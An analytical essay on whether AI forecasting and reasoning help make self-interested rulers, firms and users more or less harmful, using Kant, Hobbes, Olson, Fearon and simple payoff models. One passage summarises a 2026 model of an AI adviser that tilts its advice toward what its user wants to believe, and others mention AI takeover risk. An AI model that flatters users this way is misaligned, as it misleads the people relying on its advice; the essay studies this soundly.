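# Whether better information and reasoning from AI make self-interested rulers, firms and users more dangerous

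## The question, its terms and the two answers

AI systems can give their users more accurate beliefs and help them reason from those beliefs. When a user has power over others and cares mostly about himself, it is unclear whether this is good for everyone else. Selfish people sometimes do harm because they don't understand what they are doing, but some of the harm they do requires considerable knowledge.

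Better information can make a self-interested ruler less dangerous in some cases and more dangerous in others. Suppose a ruler's officials lie about the harvest, so he keeps collecting grain from a province that has none to spare, and its people starve. An honest report would have stopped him, because he did not want to lose the tax those farmers paid. Now suppose a ruler has accurate files on who meets whom at the docks, where workers are planning a strike. He uses the files to arrest the dozen people organising it, and the strike never happens.

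The question is which of these effects is stronger as AI makes rulers, firms and ordinary users better informed and better at reasoning. The question concerns everyday self-interest. People who enjoy hurting others or are plotting to seize power raise separate problems.

In this report, the *principal* is the ruler, firm or user on whose behalf an adviser or AI system acts. A *self-interested principal* gives little weight to other people's welfare but does not seek their harm for its own sake. An example is a factory owner who dumps waste in a river to avoid paying for proper disposal.

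*Epistemic uplift* ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief) is an improvement in a principal's beliefs, forecasts or reasoning that leaves the principal's goals unchanged. The definition excludes changes in goals, though advice can bring those about too. An adviser might talk the ruler into caring about the farmers, and the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, hopes that AI will also help people with moral questions. If a ruler behaves better because his goals have changed, we learn little from his conduct about what information does by itself.

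An *intent-aligned assistant* is an AI system that tries to do what its principal wants. This narrow sense of "aligned", used in AI safety research since about 2018, concerns only the assistant's motive. An assistant that buys apples for a principal who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the principal likes. Telling it about the preference would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Some researchers use the word more broadly, to include helping people work out what they ought to value. Alignment in the narrow sense does nothing for third parties. If the factory owner doesn't care about the people downstream, his assistant will consider them only as much as he would want it to.

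### Harm by mistake and harm by interest

*Harm by mistake* is harm to others that the principal would have avoided, for the principal's own reasons, with better information or reasoning. *Harm by interest* is harm that serves the principal's goals and that a well-informed principal would still choose. The famine is harm by mistake and the arrests are harm by interest, but a single act can involve both. If a ruler takes the grain knowing that the province will go hungry but not that it will starve, the hunger is harm by interest and the deaths are harm by mistake.

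The pair comes from a distinction about politics in general that the blogger Scott Alexander drew in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), crediting a commenter called no_bear_so_low. *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, links it to an older contrast in sociology between conflict theory, in which society is a struggle between groups, and structural functionalism, in which society is a system whose parts keep it running.

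Mistake theorists, in Alexander's sketch, treat the state as a sick patient and political opponents as doctors who disagree about the diagnosis. They hope to save the world by raising intelligence, so that technocrats find the best policy and politicians know which technocrats to trust. Conflict theorists see politics as a struggle between blocs with opposed interests, and to them a clever adviser is probably someone who explains why the poor can't have more money. Mistake theorists call racism a cognitive bias, while conflict theorists think white racists have correctly judged that white supremacy keeps them on top. Better information should weaken a bias, but someone who already sees where his advantage lies has no error for it to correct.

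Alexander explained a few days later, in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), that he had exaggerated both positions on purpose. Some of the comments he collected there are more useful than the caricatures. John Schilling pointed out that a mistake theorist can grant that everybody is selfish. He argued that in almost all real conflicts the best outcome for everyone is a negotiated one, and that the facts, including the balance of power, leave a fairly narrow range of deals the parties could plausibly reach. In his view, the mistake is failing to negotiate one of those deals.

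This is a good reason to think that uplift could make selfish people less dangerous without improving their characters. However, the argument depends on the balance of power. A ruler with good information about the dockers may well negotiate with them and avoid a pointless fight, but the dockers will get a worse deal than they would have got from a ruler who knew less about them.

### Two answers, and a third

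People who expect self-interested actors to do less harm when better informed argue that much harm comes from mistakes. 80,000 Hours attributes most harmful decisions to people misunderstanding a situation, not realising what their actions will do, or missing a solution that would have been better for everyone, and it gives wars as one example. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that leaders often fight even though a settlement would be better for all of them, because they have trouble sharing information or making commitments the other side can rely on.

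Lukas Finnveden applies this idea to AI takeover and human extinction in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Hardly any powerful person wants either outcome, so Finnveden attributes most of the risk of each to "unforced errors". Finnveden's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave a more everyday example in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In 2020 President Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before he faced re-election. An AI adviser whose only goal was to maximise his chances of winning would have told him that the timetable was too slow, that trials in which volunteers agree to be infected could bring the vaccine forward by months, and which regulators were causing delays. Acting on this advice would have won him votes and given the public a vaccine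 sooner, without any change in his motives.

The opposite answer is that uplift makes self-interested principals more dangerous. People can live with selfish rulers and firms partly because rulers can't find the ringleaders of the opposition and firms can't tell which customers are desperate enough to pay double. Uplift gives them that information without changing their goals, so any harm that serves those goals becomes easier to do.

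Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Shulman, asked whether in the vaccine case Trump's opponents, who stood to gain from a delay, would have asked their own advisers how to cause one. Shulman replied that much of the public would find this horrible, and that such sabotage works only when voters blame the wrong party. Voters with honest AI advice would make that mistake less often, and if even 5% of them changed their votes because of such advice, the political effect could be enormous. This is a fair reply for a country with elections, where voters can get advice about as good as the politicians', but it is of little help to the dockers.

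80,000 Hours also relies on the claim that people with truly malicious intentions are uncommon. That may be true, but people can dump waste into a river without bearing malice towards anyone downstream. The article counts polluted rivers among the harms that usually come from some failure of fact-checking, prediction or negotiation. This seems too generous, because a firm that saves money by dumping generally knows where its waste goes. Better negotiation might prevent the harm if the people downstream could pay the firm to stop, but better information alone would not. 80,000 Hours concedes the general point that better tools will sometimes help people pursue goals that hurt others.

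Both answers are based on what the informed principal does. On a third answer, whether information makes a principal more or less dangerous also depends on what the same principal would have done without it. Suppose that 5,000 people work at the docks, 12 of them are organising the strike, and a ruler who has the files would arrest only those 12. Without the files, a frightened ruler might send in troops and lock up 400 people, in which case having the files spares 388 people from arrest. But a ruler unwilling to do that, perhaps because the ships would stand idle, might raise wages instead. In that case, having the files leads to 12 arrests and leaves 5,000 people without a raise.

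The third answer seems right but incomplete. It leaves open how often poorly informed rulers lash out and how often they give way. Many rulers are poorly informed, because repression teaches people to hide their views (political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma). Under all the answers, a principal who is free to ignore a forecast can't expect to lose by having it, at least where nobody else reacts to what he knows, but the people he acts on have no comparable protection.

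### How much uplift AI already provides

This question matters only if principals can learn things from AI that they couldn't already find out. Forecasting is a convenient test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup open to people and machines. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, another AI came fifth in a field of hundreds, on questions such as whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The best systems use the same large language models as ordinary chatbots, but developers have models from different companies research separate parts of a question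 and then debate the answer. Developers can also restrict a system to old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and adjust its instructions until its forecasts improve.

The result of a single cup could be luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. A team of ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The humans did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a principal needs to use one of the better bots.

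The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar verdict in July 2026 on the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people whose predictions are far better than most. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recorded a change of mind. A year earlier de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and now thinks them close. (De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies that build these systems.)

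Self-interested principals are already paying for this. A co-founder of Preseen told the news agency AFP, in the report The Straits Times carried, that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated, and has worked for the British government. A company that knows which rules are coming can prepare to obey them or to lobby against them.

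Most contest questions, though, are about what will happen. A ruler wants to know what will happen if he does something, such as whether the strike will collapse or spread if he arrests the twelve. In the 2026 essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters on these questions.

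Causal questions are harder still. Rulers tend to make arrests when unrest is already rising, so a forecaster could correctly expect more unrest in months with arrests and still not know whether the arrests cause it. In principle, an AI can handle this by making a great many conditional forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

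An AI that forecasts well may still give dishonest advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) models an AI that knows more than the person it advises and cares about both accuracy and that person's perceived welfare. The AI tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. Some people don't notice the tilt and mistake flattery for information. Those who do notice can discount the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice tracks the facts less closely. Rulers have long had human advisers who flatter them, and an AI that did the same would help them less than its scores in forecasting contests suggest.

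### What each kind of evidence can show

If the effect of uplift depends on what a principal would have done knowing less, evidence should be judged by how close it comes to making that comparison. Experiments on people come closest. Researchers can inform a randomly chosen group of subjects and see whether they treat a stranger worse than uninformed subjects do. But the stakes are usually small, and no subject has a ruler's power, such as command of a police force. Tests of AI assistants allow the same control, since a researcher can change one line of the instructions and see whether the assistant now deceives a customer for its user's benefit. But these tests measure conduct in a staged task, on models that go out of date within months, and they seldom show what the user would have done alone.

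Statistical studies of states, such as work on targeted arrests in China, examine real rulers who learned more about their citizens in some places and years than in others. But surveillance rarely increases on its own, so its effect is hard to isolate. A government that buys cameras may also be hiring police. Much of the data also predates the current generation of AI. Firms leave better records, because every price is a data point, but competitors and courts constrain them in ways that they don't constrain a dictator. Case reports can trace one false figure from the official who wrote it down to the order that killed people, which no regression can do. However, they are mostly about disasters, and few people write about a ruler who read an accurate report and gave way.

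Formal models supply the missing comparison by assumption. The modeller decides what the ruler wants and what the subjects can do, then works out how the ruler behaves with more information and with less. This can show how an effect might arise and which assumption it depends on, though real rulers may not resemble the one in the model. Philosophical argument can cover motives that the models leave out, but it can't establish how often anything happens. Tests of whether AI gives rulers accurate information address the earlier question of whether a ruler gets any uplift. He gets none if his AI repeats the comfortable falsehoods his officials told him. These tests don't show what he will do with accurate information once he has it.

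## Arguments over whether cleverer self-interest is milder or more harmful

People argued about clever, selfish rulers long before AI. Optimists have usually held that selfish people gain from peace and cooperation, and so will behave better once they understand this. Each version of the argument relies on some fact about the selfish person's situation, such as how badly he needs other people. Better information can change that fact as well as reveal it, and the argument then no longer gives a reason to expect better behaviour.

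### Kant's devils and Hobbes's fool

Critics of republics said that only a nation of angels could run one, because human beings are too selfish. Immanuel Kant replied in 1795, in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace*, that the problem of organising a state has a solution "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent".

Kant imagines rational devils who all need general laws to survive, although each would secretly like to be exempt. He argues that a constitution can set their selfish inclinations against one another, so that a devil who tries to cheat is opposed by others who would lose by it. He concludes that they will behave in public as if none of them wanted to cheat, without their characters having to improve.

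Kant argued that devils can have a decent state if they are clever. They must be able to see that they need laws, and punishment deters only those who can see it coming. It doesn't follow that making one devil cleverer improves his conduct. A devil who overrates his chance of fooling the tax inspector will cheat and get caught, and a more accurate estimate would deter him. But with an accurate estimate he can also see when he would get away with it. If all the devils get the same AI, the cheats will have better schemes and their neighbours will have better ways of catching them. If only one devil gets it, he gains an advantage over the others.

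A ruler is the hardest case, as Kant had admitted eleven years earlier in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He wrote that man needs a master to stop him from abusing his freedom, but the master can only be another man, who needs a master too. Kant thought that anyone with nobody above him would always abuse his freedom, and that the problem had no complete solution. The argument about devils therefore covers a ruler only as far as courts, parliaments or rivals can force him to obey the law.

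In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes tried to show that cheating one's partners is stupid as well as unjust. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he answers a "fool" who believes that justice does not exist. The fool reasons that since everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment, it makes sense for a person to keep or break agreements, whichever benefits him more. He thinks breaking them makes most sense when the prize would let the winner ignore other people's power, as when an heir kills his father for the throne.

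Hobbes replied that nobody can defend himself by strength or wit alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. A group will take him in or keep him only if its members misjudge him, and he can't sensibly stake his life on mistakes he can't foresee. Hobbes thought that a traitor who gained the throne was lucky, and that his success didn't make the decision wise.

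The reply depends on what a cheat can know, and AI could change that. A cheat with good forecasts and a file on each ally may be able to work out which of them will overlook a betrayal. If the allies have AI too, they will overlook fewer betrayals.

The need for allies also depends on a rough equality of strength. Hobbes held that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. The ruler's files on the dockers weaken both defences, because he learns of the plot early and arrests the people who would have organised the others. He still needs police to make the arrests, so Hobbes's argument gives him a reason to keep his word to them, but not to the dockers.

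### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

The philosopher David Gauthier revived this project in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He started from situations in which everyone ends up worse off than necessary because each person pursues his own interest directly. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs. A constrained maximiser gives up some chances to cheat, but other people become willing to deal with him.

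Whether honesty serves self-interest better than cheating depends on how easily people can spot a cheat. Suppose two honest traders each earn 3 from a deal, each earns 1 if there is no deal, and a cheat earns 5 from an honest partner. If partners see through a cheat with probability *s* and refuse to deal with him, he can expect to earn 5 − 4*s*, which is less than 3 when *s* is above one half. Gauthier assumed that people can read one another's intentions imperfectly, but better than by guessing. An AI would lower *s* if it coached a liar and raise it if it checked his record for his partners.

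Jean Hampton, a philosopher who wrote about Hobbes, described a difficulty that also affects Gauthier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. Whether people fight in the absence of an agreement because they are greedy and afraid or because cheating is the rational choice, the same cause will remain after they sign one. Gauthier answered that people can retrain themselves not to think first of their own interest, but many commentators doubt this. Such retraining also requires more than better information and reasoning, because an adviser who supplied only facts and forecasts would leave an ordinary maximiser of self-interest still looking for chances to cheat.

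Gauthier revised the theory in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now described rational people as looking for outcomes in which nobody could gain more without someone else getting less. Among these, they compare each person's gain from cooperation with the most he could have gained, and choose the outcome in which the smallest of these proportions is as large as possible. If a ruler could gain at most 100 from cooperating and the dockers at most 40, a deal that gives him 50 and them 20 leaves each side with half of the most it could have gained.

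This is less fair than it sounds, because each side's gains are measured from what it would have without cooperation, and a ruler who can break any strike starts from a strong position. In his original theory, Gauthier tried to exclude such advantages with a rule that nobody may bring into the bargain gains made by worsening other people's situation, because he thought people wouldn't reliably comply with terms that grew out of coercion. A ruler who can detect resistance early has less need to worry about noncompliance.

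Contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people, offers little to those who have nothing to trade and can't make trouble. A strict contractarian would consider it irrational to treat the truly powerless as equals. Critics say this leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills went further. Pateman argued that men have had an implicit contract to dominate women, and Mills argued that white people have had one to dominate everyone else. When the members of such a group cooperate well, they can make life worse for people outside it.

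Contractarians can reply that women and non-white people were able to cooperate for mutual benefit, so it was irrational to exclude them. On this view, racial domination rests on a mistake about who would make a good partner. That is true only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperation than from force, which is not guaranteed.

### Olson's stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that rulers can have a motive for restraint even when their subjects are much weaker than they are. Where there is no government, roving bandits steal whatever they find, so people invest and produce little, and there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and monopolises the theft can do better by taking a regular share as tax. If he expects to stay, he gains when his subjects produce more, so he keeps order and pays for other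 public goods.

Suppose a ruler takes 40% of the country's output. He will build a road that costs 1 million and raises output by 3 million, because his share is 1.2 million. He won't build one that costs the same but raises output by 2 million, because he would get back only 800,000, although the country would still gain. His interests only partly match his subjects'. According to Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle*, Olson argues that even a self-interested majority would set lower taxes than this ruler does.

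The argument holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power for a long time. Olson noted that a ruler who expects a short tenure gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he would collect from it in his remaining time. If an orchard is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last 20 years can collect 200 by leaving it alone. One who expects to last five years would collect only 50, so he takes the orchard. Olson added that nobody can be sure who will succeed a dictator, and concluded that autocracies rarely do well economically for more than a generation.

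Uplift can help a ruler like this to behave better. If he taxes so heavily that farmers stop planting, he loses money, and an honest adviser would tell him to take less. But an AI can also forecast how long he will reign. A ruler who wrongly expects a coup might take less once he has a better forecast, while a complacent one might start looting when he learns that he has three years left. Olson's argument depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power, so accurate expectations can push him either way.

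The argument that cleverer self-interest makes a ruler milder also depends on his needing his subjects' work. If most of his revenue comes from oil wells, or from factories that run with few workers, he loses little when the population is poor and sick. Even a ruler who does need his subjects wants to collect as much as he can in the long run. If he doesn't know what each household can pay, he has to set a single rate that the poorest farmers can survive, which leaves richer farmers with something extra. Better information lets him take that too. Olson gave good reasons to prefer a settled bandit to a roving one, but they don't show that subjects are better off when the settled bandit has better records.

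### Fearon on wars between rational states

Kant thought trade would push states towards peace even if they had no moral motive, because war is bad for business. James Fearon's 1995 article explains why rational leaders may still fight even when a settlement would leave them all better off.

Suppose states A and B both want a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 40 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B fractions *a* and *b* of the prize's value, both prefer a split to war when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. War always costs something, so this range always exists, provided that the states can divide the prize.

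One of Fearon's explanations is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's army is strong, giving A a 50% chance of victory, or weak, giving A an 80% chance, and considers these equally likely. A could demand 60 of the 100, which B would accept in either case, or 90, which B would accept only if its army is weak. Demanding 90 gets A 90 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half. That averages 65, which is more than the certain 60, so A takes the risk. If B is strong, they fight a war that A would have avoided had it known. B can't prevent this by announcing that its army is strong, because it would make the same announcement if its army were weak.

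If A had an AI that could distinguish a strong B from a weak one, A would demand 60 from the first and 90 from the second, and there would be no war. This is a benefit, above all for the soldiers. But A receives all of the measured gain, because a strong B gets 40 whether it fights or settles, and a weak one gets 10 with or without the AI.

The benefit also depends on A having been reckless. If A had thought B three times as likely to be strong as weak, the bigger demand would have been worth only 52.5 on average, so A would have asked for 60 and had peace anyway. Better information would then prevent no war and leave a weak B 30 worse off.

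Fearon also described wars that perfect information wouldn't prevent. They arise from commitment problems, in which a state can't make a believable promise because it will later have a reason to break it. For example, the province might yield 100 in each of the next two decades. A declining state might have a 60% chance of winning it permanently if it fought today, but only a 10% chance in ten years. A war would again cost each side 10.

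Fighting now is worth 110 to the declining state (60% of 200, minus a cost of 10). Its rival can offer it all of the first decade's revenue, but that is only 100. The rival could also promise it 20 from the second decade, which would leave both states better off than war. But by then the declining state would have nothing to gain by fighting, so its rival would have no selfish reason to pay. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both governments know these figures. If it had failed to notice how fast its rival was growing, it might have stayed at peace.

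Rulers can also have trouble making promises that their subjects believe. Dockers might call off a strike if the ruler promised not to arrest its twelve organisers afterwards, but they have less reason to believe him if they know he has accurate files on all of them.

### Cognitive enhancement without better morals

The best-known philosophical argument on the pessimistic side concerns cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants and genetic changes to make people think better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that this would be dangerous without extensive moral enhancement as well, and that the danger is a reason against it. They noted that some people are willing to do great harm. As science advances, weapons of mass destruction become easier to make, so small groups and eventually individuals may be able to build them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that science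 without reliably improving anyone's motives.

They granted that cognitive enhancement would have benefits, and left open whether this reason outweighs all others. They called for research on moral enhancement to go alongside cognitive enhancement.

They worry about a destructive minority. If one person in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 of them, and if even one could succeed, the decency of everyone else would offer little protection. An ordinarily selfish person, such as a factory owner who dumps waste, has no wish to start an epidemic and might catch the disease himself. The part of the argument about catastrophe therefore doesn't apply to self-interested principals.

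The premise that people can become more capable without becoming kinder does carry over to selfish people. They also far outnumber murderous people, so the harm they do can add up even though each of them does much less. Persson and Savulescu came closer to this argument in a 2012 book, where they argued that ordinary people care too little about strangers and the distant future to deal with problems such as climate change. Even there, the case against cleverness is weaker than it is for terrorists, because a selfish person with a better mind may find a cheaper source of clean energy and sell it.

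The philosopher John Harris argued in 2011 that a lot of immorality rests on false beliefs and prejudice, and that the obvious cure is reason combined with education. A racist, for example, believes things about other people that aren't true. If Harris is right, better thinking is itself a kind of moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu answered that knowing what is good isn't enough, because a person also needs a motive strong enough to overcome selfish impulses.

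Each side is right in some cases, as two landlords can illustrate. One turns away foreign tenants because he wrongly thinks they don't pay their rent. If he sees the figures, he will let to them because he wants the money. The other knows that foreign tenants pay on time and that other landlords turn them away, so he charges them double. The second landlord has no false belief to correct, and the first may also start charging double once he understands the market.

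J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon made a different objection in 2015, that nobody can cleanly separate enhancing people's thinking from enhancing their morals. Improving their thinking partly means aiming at moral goods that good thinking requires, and improving their morals partly means improving their thinking. A judge who won't listen fairly to both sides, for instance, will often get the facts wrong as well as treat people badly.

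This is a plausible account of how a person's mind improves. It is less convincing for advice from AI, because the adviser can weigh the evidence fairly and hand over only the result. A ruler who asks which dockers are organising the strike may get a careful, impartial answer without becoming any more careful or impartial himself. He can therefore get good judgement without good character more easily from AI than from a drug that changed his own mind.

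### Better decisions for institutions

People who try to improve the decisions of governments and companies have had much the same dispute. It became explicit around 2021 among effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. Some of their work was "value-neutral", such as developing forecasting methods or better voting systems for anyone to use. Other work was "value-oriented", and either tried to change an institution's aims or helped only institutions whose aims were already good.

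The Effective Institutions Project, a group that studies how to improve powerful institutions, said an institution can produce better outcomes by adopting more altruistic goals or by getting better at achieving the goals it already has. The group warned that the second route can produce results that are good for the institution and bad for the world, and recommended it only for institutions above some minimum standard. When the group sought feedback on a definition that mentioned both routes, most respondents disliked the part about bringing institutions' aims closer to those of effective altruism. Several thought efforts to improve an institution should serve its own preferences.

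A rough formula proposed in the 2021 debate treats an institution's benefit to the world as its value-alignment (how well its aims fit the public good) multiplied by the quality of its decisions and by other factors, such as its power. Under this formula, better decisions increase the good an institution does if its aims are good and the harm it does if they are harmful.

The formula is harder to apply to self-interest, because a purely selfish ruler's interests match the public's in some decisions and conflict with them in others. He wants farmers to survive and bring in the harvest, for example, but he also wants to break a dock strike. Giving him a single alignment value of about zero, on the grounds that he is neither for nor against the public good, would imply that better decisions make no difference. It makes more sense to apply the formula to one decision at a time, with a positive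 value for protecting the harvest and a negative one for breaking the strike. The overall effect then depends on which kinds of decision he faces and how much is at stake in each.

Defenders of value-neutral work replied that most institutions do more good than harm even when they pursue private aims, since companies generally make things people want. That may be true, but a few very harmful industries could outweigh many useful ones, and nobody in the debate had worked out whether they do. Defenders also argued that well-intentioned people would adopt the new tools first, because the tools spread through their professional networks. This has not happened so far with AI forecasting if hedge funds are the quickest buyers.

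In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) argued that making an actor more benevolent is almost always good, while making an actor more intelligent can be harmful if the actor's benevolence is below some threshold. They counted accurate beliefs, foresight and problem-solving as "intelligence", and money, political influence and force as "power". They still thought intelligence was safer to increase than power, because greater intelligence may help a well-meaning actor notice that a plan is bad, whereas more power only helps the actor carry it out. *Key characteristics for evaluating future global governance* applies the same framework to institutions that might one day govern the world.

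How benevolent self-interested principals must be to learn safely depends on what they learn. MichaelA and JustinShovelain suggested that an authoritarian government that is selfish but not sadistic might be benevolent enough to learn safely about the world's most important problems, but not about biotechnology. By the same reasoning, a ruler could have excellent famine forecasts without being able to identify the organisers of a strike. However, a general-purpose AI helps with both, and it is hard to improve someone's reasoning only on harmless subjects.

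### Selfish people with aligned AI

Researcher Matthew Barnett has applied the pessimistic view to everyone who will use AI. He argues that if developers learn to make AI systems do what people want, the main effect will be to make people much richer. People spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett cites American data from 2019 in which gifts and charity made up about 3% of household spending. He concludes that people will use such AI mostly to increase their own consumption.

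Barnett is concerned about consumption only when it conflicts with someone else's welfare. Many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but keep eating meat because they enjoy it. He thinks similar conflicts could arise with AI systems that can suffer, if their suffering made them more productive. The spending data support his claim about motives better than his prediction, since they don't show what people would do if kindness required very little sacrifice. AI might, for example, produce meat without animals at a lower price.

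Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, replied that he worried less about selfishness than about moral, philosophical and strategic errors. He would rather make people more philosophically competent first and less selfish later. He also expected very rich people to run out of selfish things to buy, leaving more of their resources for moral projects. Barnett was doubtful, because people today are far richer than their ancestors and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of their income. He also thought that economic forces had shaped history much more than moral reasoning had.

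They disagree partly about what counts as an error. Wei Dai classed arms races and other wasteful competition as strategic errors, and suspected that Barnett would blame them on selfishness. An arms race can be a mistake for the countries taken together even if each is right to keep arming as long as the other does. Better information for each government won't end a race like that. The governments need a way to make promises that each can check, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. AI might help with the checking, but that would change what the countries can do together, not just what each believes.

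Lukas Finnveden is more hopeful that accurate beliefs will help, at least with AI takeover, because he thinks most of that risk comes from unforced errors. He adds that AI may become able to cause such problems before it becomes good at analysing them. He suggests agreeing on which AI methods to trust before anyone knows what answers they will give, because people who dislike the answers would otherwise have a motive to call the methods unreliable.

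Finnveden's argument about errors is strong because a takeover would hurt the person who caused it, but it would hurt other people too. Suppose the head of an AI company correctly believes that its next system has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of making him the richest person alive. He might accept those odds, while billions of people who would gain much less face the same risk. Correct beliefs will stop him only if the danger is greater than he would accept for himself, and he may go ahead even then if he expects a competitor to build the system anyway.

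The research group Forethought set out a wider range of possibilities in a 2026 essay. AI tools could help people check claims and reason about hard decisions. They could also make the world more confusing without anyone intending it, or help powerful people mislead everyone else. Forethought expects these effects to reinforce themselves, because good information helps people choose reliable sources, while bad information may leave them unable to tell that anything is wrong.

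They add that people can corrupt public debate without a grand plan, because they can persuade themselves that what suits them is true. This is a problem for the hopeful side, since a selfish person may prefer a reassuring AI to an accurate one. A factory owner who doesn't want to know what is in the river can choose an assistant that won't bring it up.

One reader of the essay objected that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics, programming and persuasion, where it gets fast feedback, but barely improving in philosophy and long-term strategy. Forecasting is a partial counterexample, because the best systems now come close to the best human forecasters. But if the objection holds for philosophy, selfish people will get better means of pursuing their goals sooner than they get the philosophical competence Wei Dai discusses.

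Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends both using AI to improve humanity's decisions and giving more power to responsible actors. These recommendations complement each other because it matters who gets the better information. The 2026 essay mentions the possibility that elites will keep accurate beliefs for themselves while everyone else's become badly distorted. That would remove the protection Hobbes and Gauthier relied on, because only the elites could recognise a cheat.

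## What formal models predict when a ruler learns more

A formal model of a clever, selfish ruler has to include what he would have done if he had known less, which philosophers who argue about such rulers rarely specify.

### When nobody reacts to what the ruler knows

The oldest result concerns a person who decides alone. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible purpose. For example, an official reports the harvest correctly, and a clerk copies his reports but alters one in ten at random. A ruler with the official's reports can do anything he could have done with the clerk's, because he could make the random changes himself. The official's reports are therefore at least as useful to the ruler, whatever he wants.

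Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world. If one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, the poorer source is equivalent to the better one with noise added. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent test, that the better source leaves people less uncertain on average by every standard measure.

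A free forecast can't lower a lone decision-maker's expected payoff, even though an accurate source will sometimes mislead him. The statistician Leonard Savage explained that this is because he is free to ignore the forecast. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the result requires that the information be free, that the person's preferences stay the same, and that he update his beliefs by the rules of probability. Wheeler argues that even then there are exceptions for people who can only put a range on a probability, because new evidence can make the range wider.

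The theorem covers only the decision-maker's own payoff. A small example shows that the people his decision affects can gain or lose when he learns more.

Suppose a harvest is equally likely to be good or bad, and a ruler must decide whether to impose a grain levy before he knows which. In a good year, the ruler gains 10 from the levy and his subjects lose 2. In a bad year, the levy forces farmers to eat their seed corn, so they lose 50 and he loses 10 in later taxes. Without a levy, his subjects lose nothing.

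Suppose a ruler gets 2 when he leaves the farmers alone, perhaps because he can tax their trade instead. Without a forecast, the levy is worth 0 to him on average, so he does not impose it. With an accurate forecast, he imposes it in good years. His subjects' average loss rises from 0 to 1, because they now lose 2 half the time.

A poorer ruler gets −1 when he leaves the farmers alone, because he has to borrow to pay his soldiers. Without a forecast he imposes the levy every year, since his average payoff from it is 0, and his subjects lose 26 on average. With a forecast he spares them in bad years, and their average loss falls to 1.

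Once they have the forecast, the two rulers act identically. It leaves one population worse off by 1 and the other better off by 25, and this difference comes entirely from what each ruler would have done without it. The rulers gain about equally, with the richer one going from 2 to 6 and the poorer one from 0 to 4.5. Subjects can therefore infer very little about whether to welcome forecasts from how much their ruler would pay for them.

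The same reasoning applies to any single act that always harms the subjects, provided that nobody changes their behaviour because of what the ruler knows. If he would otherwise not act, information can only make him more likely to, and if he would otherwise act, it can only make him less likely to.

This example favors the optimistic view, because the levy hurts the subjects most in the years when it also hurts the ruler. If the levy instead costs the subjects 50 in good years and 2 in bad ones, an informed ruler imposes it only when it does the most damage, and they lose 25 on average. The richer ruler's subjects then go from 0 to −25 when their ruler becomes informed, while the poorer ruler's go from −26 to −25. Arresting strike leaders is more like this second version, since the arrests that help a ruler most are often the ones that hurt the dockers most.

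### When other people know that he knows

Savage's argument fails once other people respond. A ruler can ignore what his informers tell him, but he may be unable to convince others that he will. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) makes the general point that Blackwell's result, which holds for a player facing only nature, can fail when there are several players.

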